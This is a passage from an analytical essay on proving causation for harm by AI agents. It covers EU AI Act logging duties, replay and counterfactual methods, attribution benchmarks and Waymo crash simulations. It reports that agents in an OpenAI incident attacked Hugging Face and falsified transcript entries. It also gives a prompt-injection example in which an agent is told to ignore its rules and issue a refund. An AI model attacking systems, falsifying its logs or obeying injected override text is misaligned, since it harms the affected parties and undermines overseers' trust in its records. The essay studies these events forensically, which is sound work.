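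A court would reach different counterfactuals from the two accounts, because removing a single attacker would stop the whole attack, while removing one of 700 might not. METR's account is probably more reliable on numbers and motives, because METR had the agents' reasoning and Hugging Face did not. But Hugging Face was better placed to see what had happened to its own data.

At first, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had the whole story, which is the problem R11 addresses. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* how OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

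Even METR's records were incomplete, and METR estimates that its transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but they are a good reason to keep logs where the agent cannot change them. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. METR also used AI agents to do much of the reading, and some of those agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while.

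OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave several questions out of the investigation, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the security breach extended. The records also do not show whether the other agents would have attacked Hugging Face without an agent that acted as a coordinator, though they suggest that it was influential. While it was active, it sent about 10 percent of all the assignments that agents gave one another, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to it.

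An investigator might test that by re-running the group without the coordinator. METR could not do this with the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers after the incident. Mahale's specification does not address this problem. R7 requires a record of which model and software the agent used, but no requirement obliges anyone to keep that model available, and even a perfect record is of limited use for replay if the model no longer runs.

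### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

Companies have reasonable objections to keeping all these records. The simplest is cost, which varies a great deal between the requirements. Mahale says that R1, R2, R4, R7, R8 and R12 change what a company records but barely change the amount. The records for R3 and R9 grow with the number and length of runs. R10 and R11 are matters of policy, and R11 needs the cooperation of every company involved.

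R6, the probability of each option, takes the most storage. Suppose a model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from 100,000 possibilities, and the log uses two bytes for each probability. A run of a million tokens would need 200 gigabytes, while its text would take a few megabytes. Many of the transcripts METR read were several times longer than a million tokens. Keeping only the 20 most likely options for each token would cut the storage more than a thousandfold.

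Mahale expects companies to try to weaken R6 and says that dropping it would make the results less precise but not impossible. That may understate the loss. Mahale ran simulations in which a change shifted the model's probabilities slightly. With the full probabilities, the replay could reproduce the original choice 82 percent of the time. Without them, the figure fell as low as 0.4 percent with 100,000 options. These artificial examples may exaggerate the problem for real models, but they suggest that a company should test a less detailed log before relying on it.

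Analysis can cost more than storage. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits in six days of work at OpenAI. An investigation on that scale would make no sense for B's claim of 15,000 euros. B's case involves only one agent and one deletion, so an expert could probably examine it for far less, but many claims will be too small to justify even a modest replay.

Privacy is a harder objection, because an agent's inputs can include other people's data. A's agent may have opened files with the names and addresses of B's customers, and R3 and R10 together would have A keep them for as long as the technical documentation, which the AI Act requires to be kept for ten years. EU data protection law generally requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, confirms that data protection law still applies to personal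 data processed under the Act. Mahale notes the conflict but does not try to resolve it. A could keep full records for a few months and preserve the relevant ones after an incident. That would work for a deleted volume, which people notice immediately, but not for harm discovered years later.

Records can also expose a developer's trade secrets, such as the model's private reasoning or the developer's instructions to it. To limit this risk, OpenAI let three outside researchers study unredacted transcripts on its premises but allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. A court could similarly let an expert examine the records in confidence. OpenAI gave METR access voluntarily, however, and METR acknowledges that its wish not to deter other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.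 An expert acting under a court's orders would have less reason to worry about deterring future invitations.

### Logging duties in EU law

The AI Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those that assess whether people are creditworthy. The Act calls a system's developer the provider. Mahale identifies the following duties as relevant to an agent that helps a bank decide on loans.

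| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
| 18 | The developer keeps the technical documentation for ten years | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | The developer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 21 | The developer gives authorities access to those logs on a reasoned request | 2 December 2027 |
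| 26(6) | The deployer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| 73(6) | The developer investigates serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | The deployer explains the AI system's role in a decision to the person affected | 2 August 2026 |

The duties in the first five rows were due to start in August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk systems covered by the EU product laws in Annex I have until 2 August 2028. A type of system on the market before the relevant cut-off date can remain exempt until its design changes significantly.

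As Mahale points out, this leaves about 16 months when developers must investigate serious incidents and people can demand explanations, but the Act does not yet require the logs that would support either. Even those duties may be disputed in the meantime, because the postponement also covers the section of the Act that defines which systems are high-risk.

Article 73(6) comes closest to addressing causation. It requires the developer to inform the authorities before altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. But it does not specify what records the investigation should use. Article 86 gives a rejected loan applicant the right to learn the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but not which of the agent's steps produced the result.

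When Article 12 does apply, it will leave most of the detail to developers. It requires enough logging to identify risks, monitor the system after its release, and help deployers supervise it. It lists minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The bank's log could therefore comply with the Act and still lack the detail needed for a replay. The minimum retention period is six months for logs and ten years for documentation, so the record of what the system did may be deleted years before the description of the system.

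A technical standard could fill in the details. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for one, but specified only that it cover everything in Article 12. The resulting draft, prEN 18229-1, is the first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that a related international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft.

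The opening pages of the European draft, which are free to read, define traceability for the purposes of Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of a system's functioning to check that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent could pass that check and still cause harm, and the log might not show which step caused it.

Under the draft, the developer decides how much traceability is appropriate. But if a possible harm is irreversible, the developer must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, which could take much longer than six months. The draft defines harm as injury to people's health or interference with their fundamental rights. Property damage counts only if it can lead to one of these, so a shop's lost orders would normally not qualify.

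CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a faster procedure for AI standards that skips the final vote if the comment stage goes well and leaves any comments for the next version. If they use it here, a request to add the data needed for replay would come too late for the first edition.

None of these logging duties is likely to apply to A's agent. Cutting a cloud bill is not one of the high-risk uses in Annex III. Under Regulation 2026/1744, a system meant only for automation or service efficiency does not perform a safety function, so the agent is not high-risk on that ground either. Whether B gets a useful log therefore depends on A's own habits, the contract, and how the court treats missing evidence. B could have asked in advance for numbered steps, full inputs and outputs, and a promise to preserve everything after an incident. A could have agreed to all of that alone, but keeping a record of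 the random choices would also have required the model developer's agreement.

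## Re-running the agent from its records

A replay restores an agent to an earlier point of a recorded run and lets it continue, with or without a change. In B's case, an expert could restore A's agent to the moment before the deletion, add a label naming B to the list of volumes, and see what the agent does. Replay suits questions about the agent's choices, such as whether it would still have deleted the volume if A had told it to ask first. It cannot show what would have happened outside the agent, including what the employee with the ticket would have done, whether the outage on day two would still have occurred, or how B's customers would have acted.

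### Reading the transcript

Many published explanations of agent failures are produced without re-running the agent. A person or another AI model reads the transcript of a failed run and names the step that went wrong. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested this approach in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, using Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs in which people had marked the responsible agent and step. The best method named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent.

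Newer models do better, though not reliably. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) scored a range of methods on 126 of the same runs. The best method found the marked step 45 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for random guessing.

A much larger successor from 2026, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 deliberately caused failures. Its makers replayed the start of a successful run exactly and then injected a mistake, so they know where each run went wrong. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 1,251 of the text-only runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna found the injected mistake in 33 percent of them when it read the whole transcript at once and in 64 percent when it went through step by step. Random guessing scored 26 percent. *ReCast*'s own specialised system, trained on other runs from the same collection, reached 91 percent.

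The system scored only 45 and 33 percent on the two parts of the original Who&When, where it had been trained on different data. The 91 percent may therefore partly reflect training to spot one kind of staged mistake, and an expert should not expect the same accuracy on a real accident.

Some high scores come from the way people assign the labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on the sets of failures they examined. In most of these failures, the agent gave up and handed the task to a person. No single action had made success impossible, so by convention the label went on the step where the agent gave up, usually near the end. Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to look for a step that did make success impossible,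 and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. On failures that had such a step, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, compared transcript reading with replay. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restarted the agent from many points along each run, and measured how often it then succeeded. They also asked four AI models to read the transcripts and mark the first mistake. At 66 percent of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success did not fall. The models identified the step where it fell most in only 7 of 188 answers. A human reader with a software background may be no better. Of 10 steps that this person marked and the team measured, the chance of success did not fall at 5.

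In 81 percent of the runs, the agent was only reading something at the decisive step, often when it adopted a wrong idea about the problem. Edits to the code were decisive in 6 percent of runs but made up 31 percent of the steps that the models marked, probably because a wrong idea is easier to see once the agent has acted on it. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the fall, so no one step could properly be called the mistake.

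The agent's log is still good evidence of what it saw and did. But if an expert names one step as the cause after only reading the log, replay would often contradict that opinion.

### Restoring, changing and continuing

Causal Agent Replay, Shah's method based on a structural causal model of the run, tests a step by changing it. The software restores the exact state from which the agent made a decision, including its standing instructions, tool descriptions and every message so far. It then changes one thing and lets the agent make every later decision anew until the run ends. Because an agent's choices depend partly on chance, the software repeats the continuation many times. It compares how often the bad outcome occurs with the change and how often it would occur without it, and gives a confidence interval for the difference.

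Shah allows five kinds of change:

| Change | Example in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Redraw the agent's decision and alter nothing else | The agent chooses again between deleting and checking |
| Force a particular action | The agent has to check the volume's traffic |
| Replace what a tool returned | The list of volumes now shows B's name |
| Edit the earlier context | A's instructions now say to ask before deleting |
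| Swap the model from that point on | A different model finishes the clean-up |

The legal claim determines which of these is relevant. In a negligence claim, the court considers what would have happened if A had taken reasonable care, so the expert should edit A's instructions or replace the list of volumes with a properly labelled one. Redrawing the decision shows only whether the agent might have acted differently by chance, and a firm has no duty to ensure a lucky outcome.

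The number of continuations affects how precisely the expert can estimate the label's effect. Suppose, as before, that the agent deletes the volume in 70 percent of runs without a label and in 60 percent with one. If the expert runs 100 continuations of each kind, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 23 percentage points, so the label might have no effect. With 1,000 of each, the interval runs from about 6 to 14 points.

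Even exact rates would not establish whether the label would have prevented the deletion that morning. Confounding is not a concern here because the expert chose which runs had the label, and Tian and Pearl's bounds put the probability that it would have prevented this deletion between 14 and 57 percent. The probability is exactly 14 percent if the agent chooses by drawing one number and comparing it with a threshold, as in the earlier simplified example. But a real agent draws thousands of tokens before it acts, so an expert cannot assume anything so simple.

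When the expert redraws one step, the agent also redraws every later one, which can make a harmless step appear to have caused the harm. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. If the expert redraws the look-up, the agent decides afresh about the refund and may refuse, so the look-up seems to have mattered. Shah's point-of-commitment rule therefore picks the latest step whose effect is still distinguishable from zero. In this run that is the decision to refund, because redrawing a later step leaves that decision unchanged.

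That rule attributes a failure to one step, but some failures require errors at two. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, each goes wrong 30 percent of the time when redrawn, and both went wrong in the recorded run. If the expert keeps one bad step and redraws the other, the failure rate drops from 100 to 30 percent, so each step seems responsible for 70 percentage points, or 140 in total. But redrawing both lowers the failure rate to 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3), so the two steps together account for only 91 points.

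The Shapley value divides the 91-point rise in the failure rate between the two recorded steps by putting them back one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each adds. Whichever step goes back first raises the failure rate from 9 to 30 percent, or 21 points, and the second raises it from 30 to 100 percent, or 70 points. Each step goes first in half of the orders, so each gets the average, 45.5 points. A long run has too many orders to try them all, so Shah's software samples them at random.

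Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known answers, and with imitation tools. Shen and colleagues' work on real coding agents gives a better idea of the effort involved. Mapping one failed run took 331 continuations on average, and simulations based on their results suggested that even this mapping would identify the exact decisive step only 28 percent of the time. B's expert has an easier task, because the harmful action is already known and only a few changes to what came before it need testing.

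### Fresh or original randomness

An expert who changes one step has to decide whether the later steps get new random choices or keep their original ones. Mahale built a four-step example to show how much this decision matters. Each of the first three steps is a coin toss that gives 0 or 1. Step 2 is a retrieval, in which the agent looks something up, and steps 1 and 3 affect nothing. Step 4, which carries out the task, copies the result of the retrieval 90 percent of the time and gives the opposite value the other 10 percent. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the recorded run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

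The table shows how far the average outcome moves when an expert redraws each step.

| Step | Role | With fresh randomness | With the original randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | Carries out the task | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the later steps use fresh randomness, redrawing step 1 also redraws the retrieval, and the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval itself lowers the average by the same amount. More replays would not distinguish the two steps, because Mahale proves that their scores are equal on every run of this example. If the later steps keep their original random choices, redrawing step 1 changes nothing else and its score is zero.

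But reusing the original randomness can also hide the decisive step. In about one run in ten, step 4 does the opposite of the retrieval, so one is 1, the other is 0, and the outcome is 0.5. If the expert changes the retrieval, step 4 changes in the opposite direction and the outcome stays at 0.5. The retrieval then scores exactly zero, like the steps that do nothing, and it also scores zero with fresh randomness. Its influence shows up only if the expert forces step 4 to do what it did in the recorded run. Redrawing the retrieval then moves the average outcome by 0.25.

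The two influences cancel out completely because they have equal weight. Mahale tried five other weightings and got no scores of exactly zero. But nearly equal weights can still produce a misleadingly small score, and real agents may well have steps that influence the outcome in opposite ways. Mahale's example is a document that supports an approval but also leads a later check to raise a warning.

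A score of zero can also occur because the test changed nothing. Suppose A's agent would have chosen to delete the volume every time. Redrawing that choice produces another deletion and a score of zero, even though the choice destroyed the data. Mahale calls such a result the absence of a measurement.

An expert who tells the court that a step had "no effect" should therefore say how often the redraw changed what the agent did. If the redraw never changed the agent's action, the expert should force a different action and run the test again. If it did, the expert should repeat the test with the later steps held as they were, in case two influences cancelled out. The expert should also say which kind of randomness the test used, because with fresh randomness a step that did nothing may still get a large score. Fresh randomness is the only option if A's records do not include the original random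 choices.

Two competent experts could still name different steps. In 60 runs of the example, Shah's rule picked step 4 every time, while choosing the step with the largest effect under the original randomness picked the retrieval in 52. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because Shah's rule finds where the outcome became inevitable and the other method finds the step whose own action made the difference. The court will care most about the moment when the agent committed itself if B complains that A required no approval for deletions, and more about the retrieval if B complains that A gave the agent an outdated list of volumes.

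### Whether the replay matches the original run

All of this assumes that the restored agent behaves like the original, but identical requests to a model can produce different answers even without deliberate randomness. At a setting called temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely next token. Mahale cites a measurement by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens and then began to diverge. They diverged because the server handles requests in batches whose size varies with its load. Batch size slightly changes the rounding in the server's calculations, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. With software that calculates the same way for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

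One different word early in an agent's run can lead to different actions later. Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine replays exactly if its random choices start from the same number. B's expert might be able to replay the run exactly if A's agent used a model whose weights anyone can download, but probably not if it used a hosted one.

The agent's environment can also diverge. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a simulated work environment at 24 points and restored it later. They replaced the AI model with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment, whose tools failed at random. The restored copies matched the saved ones on every check, and five copies of the same state always behaved alike. But the copies diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools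 failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 cases when the failure rate was 20 percent.

The snapshots had left out how far the program was in its sequence of random numbers, so the tools failed at different moments. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, all 24 cases matched. The differences had never changed the final result of the task, so some mismatches are harmless. But checking only the final results would have missed the fault, and so would comparing the copies only with one another.

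Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history to publish a "replay certificate", a measurement of how often the restored run matches the original. None of the earlier replay methods they examined, including Shah's, came with one.

After a real incident, an expert cannot run the live system again for comparison, but can start from the beginning, repeat the recorded actions one by one, and compare each result with the log. Shen and colleagues rebuilt 70 of 94 runs this way. In the other 24, programs printed values that differed each time they ran. The researchers replaced a few of these with other runs, which a court cannot do because it has to examine the run that caused the damage.

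If an exact replay is impossible, the expert can still compare many replays that include the change with many that do not. These replays need to resemble the original run only in how often the agent does various things. However, this comparison gives the expert only two rates and the wide bounds that follow from them.

### Placebo runs

A placebo run is a replay in which the expert changes nothing. Placebo runs show how much the outcome varies by chance, and any claimed effect has to be measured against them. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this comparison. It uses 62 runs in which an agent failed at a task in the simulated back office of an online shop, such as working out what the shop owed a customer for late deliveries. Thirteen AI models read each failed run, picked one step and supplied one replacement action. The original agent then continued five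 times from the replacement and five times from its own original action, as the placebo. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the placebo success rate.

The highest score, from xAI's Grok 4.7, was +51.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from 40 to 63. The gaps between models were too small to rank them, and five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. When Canale and Soulis restarted the agent at random steps and changed nothing, it succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. Without these placebo runs, an expert could have credited those successes to a correction that did nothing.

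In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Seven of the models rewrote the email, after which all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five placebo runs. Another model changed a refund amount one step earlier. None of its five continuations succeeded, but three of the five placebo runs from the same step did, so the supposed correction probably made things worse. Five runs of each kind give only a rough estimate, and a court should expect many more runs.

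The last-step rule does well at matching labels, but it did much worse on this benchmark, where the correction has to work. When Canale and Soulis made OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of every run, its score fell by 17.1 points.

A successful correction proves that the agent could still have avoided the failure from that point, but not that the failure began there, because a good action late in a run can make up for an early mistake. Canale and Soulis also chose failures well suited to replay, keeping only those that the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely escaped when they restarted it.

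The accident that leads to a lawsuit may be much rarer. Suppose A's agent deletes the volume in only 10 percent of placebo runs, and in 8 percent of runs with a label naming B. The probability that the label would have prevented the actual deletion is then between 20 and 100 percent. The low rate in placebo runs does not help A on causation, even if A calls the deletion a fluke, because B's data would still be lost.

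When the expert changes the text the agent reads, an unchanged replay may not be a sufficient control. A label naming B adds words to the list, and any extra words might change what a model does. One of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's types of controlled change is neutral text of the same length, so B's expert could compare the label with one of equal length containing only a serial number.

The position of the new words also matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. The models openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it was presented this way. An expert testing an instruction to ask before deleting should therefore place it where A would have put it.

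The edited history also has to fit the state of the world. If the expert removes an early mistake from the transcript but leaves the damaged files in place, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen.

### When the original setup is gone

By the time B's case reaches a court, the developer may have retired the model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. A newer model may make different choices from the same records. Shen and colleagues gave two models from the same family the same tasks and tools. One solved 68 percent of the tasks, and the other, a much smaller model, solved 34 percent. If only a successor is available, the expert should at least test how often it repeats the logged decisions before drawing conclusions from its choices.

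An unchanged model can also behave differently after a change to the software or chips that run it. Mahale says that an exact replay is valid only within one fixed combination of software and chips. Mahale advises experts to measure how much unchanged replays differ and to report no effect smaller than that. An expert who has to use updated software should also use it for the placebo runs, since otherwise a difference caused by the update could be mistaken for an effect of the label.

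Tools are a more serious obstacle, because replaying a payment, an email or a deletion may carry it out again. Researchers have mostly avoided the problem. Shah excludes real tools with lasting effects, Canale and Soulis used a simulated shop, and Shen and colleagues cut their agents off from the network. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) point out that a text history is not enough to rebuild hidden state, irreversible operations or outside services that have since changed. The expert would also need snapshots of the environment and the starting numbers for its random choices.

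B's expert can avoid part of this problem by stopping the replay when the agent tries to send the deletion command, since the only question is whether the agent would have sent it. Read-only tools can return their recorded results, as long as the agent makes the same requests as in the original run.

But suppose the agent sees the new label and asks an employee at A whether the volume is still in use. Nobody asked that question in the original run, so the log contains no reply. If the expert supplies one, the agent will probably leave the volume alone after a yes and delete it after a no, so the result depends on what the expert assumes about A's staff.

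## Simulating the people and systems around the agent

A's staff, the cloud provider's systems and B's customers are outside the agent, so an expert must either model them or assume how they would have behaved. To model them, the expert builds a simulation, checks that it reproduces the recorded events, removes the agent's action and runs the simulation forward many times. A useful report gives the spread of the results and how much they depend on each assumption.

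### A model of B's shop

Suppose about 100 customers try to order from B each day, with most days between 80 and 120, and each order earns B 50 euros. If the shop is closed, 20 percent of the customers who tried to order the day before it reopens come back on the day it reopens, as do 10 percent of those who tried two days before and 5 percent of those who tried three days before. The deletion closes the shop for three days, and the unrelated outage closes it on day two.

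The expert first runs this model with the deletion left in. It predicts no orders for three days and 135 on day four, because 35 of the earlier customers return. If B's books show about 135 orders that day, the model passes the check. If they show 100, the model's return rates are too high.

Next, the expert runs the simulation without the deletion. The shop sells 100 orders on day one, none on day two, 120 on day three and 100 on day four, for a total of 320. In reality it sold 135, so B lost 185 orders, worth 9,250 euros, because of the deletion. That is less than the 10,000 euros for two full days of sales, because some of those customers came back. But it includes orders from 10 day-two customers, which the simpler sum leaves out. These customers would have returned on day three if the shop had been open, but had given up by day four.

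Daily orders vary, so the expert repeats the run thousands of times. About 95 percent of the results fall between 8,000 and 10,500 euros. That range reflects only the variation in orders, so the expert still has to test the assumptions by changing them one at a time.

| Change to the model | B's loss in euros |
|---|---|
| None | 9,250 |
| No customers come back | 10,000 |
| Day three would have been slow, with 70 orders | 8,050 |
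| The outage is missing | 13,250 |
| The employee deletes the volume that afternoon | About 0 |

The books rule out the second row, since 35 extra people ordered on day four. What the employee would have done affects the result far more than anything about the customers. If the employee would have destroyed the data in 40 percent of runs, the average loss over all runs is 5,550 euros, but B cannot recover an average under the ordinary rule. The expert should therefore tell the court separately how often the deletion made a difference and how much B lost in the runs where it did.

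An expert can easily leave out the outage by mistake. If the expert skips Pearl's abduction step and uses only what people knew on the morning of day one, the outage will occur in about one run in a hundred instead of in every run.

In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found the same mistake in driving world models, AI systems that generate video of what a car's camera would see next. The usual way to predict what would have happened if a car had braked or accelerated is to give the model only the video from before the change. The model then has no information about another car that pulled out of a side street after that point. Some developers nonetheless say that these models can show what would have happened.

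Zhang and colleagues built 186 short scenes in a driving simulator, where they could repeat a scene with a different action and record the result. On a scale where 0 means the generated video resembles a world without the event and 1 means it matches the simulator's result, two world models averaged 0.38 and 0.31. When the researchers also supplied images of what had really happened next, adjusted for the car's new position, the averages rose to 0.70 and 0.67. They mention liability assessment as one use for such predictions, but their test covered only one second after the change, too short for other drivers to respond much.

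### Reconstructed crashes

This kind of simulation is most developed for driverless cars. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) studied fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where their employer, Waymo, runs a robotaxi service. An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs, witness statements and any data the vehicles recorded. Its engineers did not know who would use the reconstructions or why. Waymo then simulated the crashes with its own driving software in place of one driver at a time.

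The 72 suitable crashes included 91 driver roles that the software could fill. In 52 of them, it replaced the driver whose unexpected move had led to the crash, and no crash occurred. In the other 39, it had to respond to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made 4 less severe. The remaining 3 were unchanged because another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The perfect score in the first group mostly reflects that the software stops at red lights and keeps to the speed limit. The second group is a harder test. A car that obeys the limit would often reach a junction seconds later than the original car and never meet the other driver, so Scanlon and colleagues adjusted the timing of each run to make the two still meet. A court might well want the same adjustment, since the purpose of careful driving is not to reach a junction later.

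Many of the original drivers were impaired, so doing better than them is a weak test. A second study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), compared the software with a modelled human who is sober and always watching the danger. Waymo calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", and says that no real driver is so consistent. NIEON's reaction time and braking force come from a statistical model of real drivers in crashes and near-crashes.

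The comparison used the 16 simulated conflicts in which Waymo's software had to brake or swerve hard. The software prevented 12 of the crashes and the modelled human prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, and the modelled human reduced it by 84 percent. Waymo first released these results in 2022. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge in the full text that they used one reconstruction of each crash and one reaction time for the modelled human, and left out most of the surrounding traffic. Changing any of these choices could easily change the software's lead of two crashes in 16.

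Waymo can also make the modelled human react faster or slower by changing one number in its reaction-time model, which *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares to choosing a faster or slower part of the human population. This lets an engineer make the test more demanding. In a lawsuit, the other side will want to know who chose the number and whether they chose it before seeing the result.

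The modelled human takes over only when the danger appears, and until then the car moves exactly as Waymo's software moved it. In one of the 16 conflicts, the real driver had been going slightly below the speed limit, while the software drove at the limit. The modelled human therefore started at the higher speed, braked too late to lose the extra speed, and ended up with a slightly higher risk of serious injury than the real driver had faced.

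### The Santa Monica collision

This choice of starting point became a public argument in 2026. On 23 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a 9-year-old who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) stated that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

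Waymo chose both the model and the baseline. Its statement omits the model's name, the reaction time and any range around the 14 mph figure. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, infers that the comparison follows the NIEON approach. He objects that such a model starts too late, because other children and double-parked cars were visible before this child was, and a careful driver would already have slowed down. He also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that a careful driver might have taken a different route.

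The starting speed can determine whether the modelled human hits the child. Suppose the modelled human is driving at 17 mph when the child comes into view, brakes as hard as NIEON did in the published study, and hits her at 14 mph. By a rough calculation, a driver with the same reaction time and braking who was doing 10 mph when she appeared at the same distance would have stopped before reaching her.

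Whether a careful driver would have been doing 10 mph is a separate question. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (March 2026), place the crash in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. The car's speed of 17 mph was therefore well within the limit, but would have been too fast in the zone it had just left. The Board had not yet determined the cause of the crash.

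The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened its own investigation five days after the crash. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) focuses mainly on the car's caution before the impact, given the time of day and the children nearby. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at the agency, told Axios that Waymo should share its video, partly to show what the child was doing before she emerged. That would let outsiders test the comparison.

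If the carelessness was in the approach speed, a simulation that keeps that speed fixed cannot rebut a negligence claim, even though Waymo may well be right that its car braked sooner than a person would have.

### Recalculating California's electricity prices

Simulation is easier when an agent's surroundings follow written rules. During California's electricity crisis, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found that flawed market rules had led to unjust and unreasonable wholesale prices. It then had the spot markets recalculated for all sales of 24 hours or less (FERC, 2018).

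The new price for each hour was based on the marginal cost (the cost of producing a little more power) of the most expensive generating unit that the grid operator had used to meet demand in its real-time market. Sellers had to refund anything they had received above that price. Suppose the most expensive unit in one hour had a marginal cost of $90 per megawatt-hour and the market had paid $250. A company that sold 100 megawatt-hours in that hour would owe 100 × ($250 − $90) = $16,000. In July 2001, FERC told a judge to determine the new price for every hour and the refund that each supplier owed.

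This was feasible because the market already had a rule for turning a list of generating units into a price, and the grid operator had recorded which units it called on. With lower prices, some owners might have offered more or less power, and other units might have run. FERC avoided predicting these changes, the hardest part of a counterfactual, by using a formula that kept the units that had actually run and changed only the price. It described the result as a proxy for competitive prices, so nobody had to prove how each seller would have behaved in a healthy market.

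The parties still argued before FERC about how to treat congestion on the power lines, whether certain balancing charges belonged in the calculation, and which generating units were eligible. The grid operator needed data on fuel and emissions costs to finish its calculations. FERC ordered it to explain exactly what it needed and to file its financial results by the end of August 2004.

In *California Pub. Util. Comm'n v. Federal Energy Reg. Comm'n* (2017), a dispute over bookkeeping, the Ninth Circuit held that FERC had acted arbitrarily when it dealt with a $5 million shortfall by counting only net buyers instead of everyone in the market. FERC was still issuing orders in the case in 2018, almost 17 years after it sent the prices to a judge.

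In B's case, the cloud provider's storage system is the part most like this market. Fixed rules determine how long a deleted volume stays recoverable and how quickly a backup loads, and an expert can test both on a copy of the system, but no such rules determine what the employee would have done.

### Models that fit the record and still fail

A model can reproduce everything that happened and still be wrong about what would have happened otherwise. The expert assumed return rates of 20, 10 and 5 percent, which fit the 135 orders on day four. But the model would pass the same check if it assumed that about 12 percent of customers came back however long they had waited, or that 35 percent came back after one day and nobody after two. B's loss would then be about 8,830 or 10,000 euros respectively, instead of 9,250.

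The check doesn't help with the employee, because a model with a careful employee and a model with a careless one both reproduce the recorded events perfectly. B would receive 9,250 euros under one model and almost nothing under the other.

A digital twin is a detailed simulation of a real system. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) shows that records of what the system did cannot certify the twin's predictions about a different action without strong assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounding. The records can, however, show that particular predictions are false. When an expert's simulation passes a test against such records, the court has learned that one attempt to refute it failed. The court should ask how likely a bad model would have been to fail the same test.

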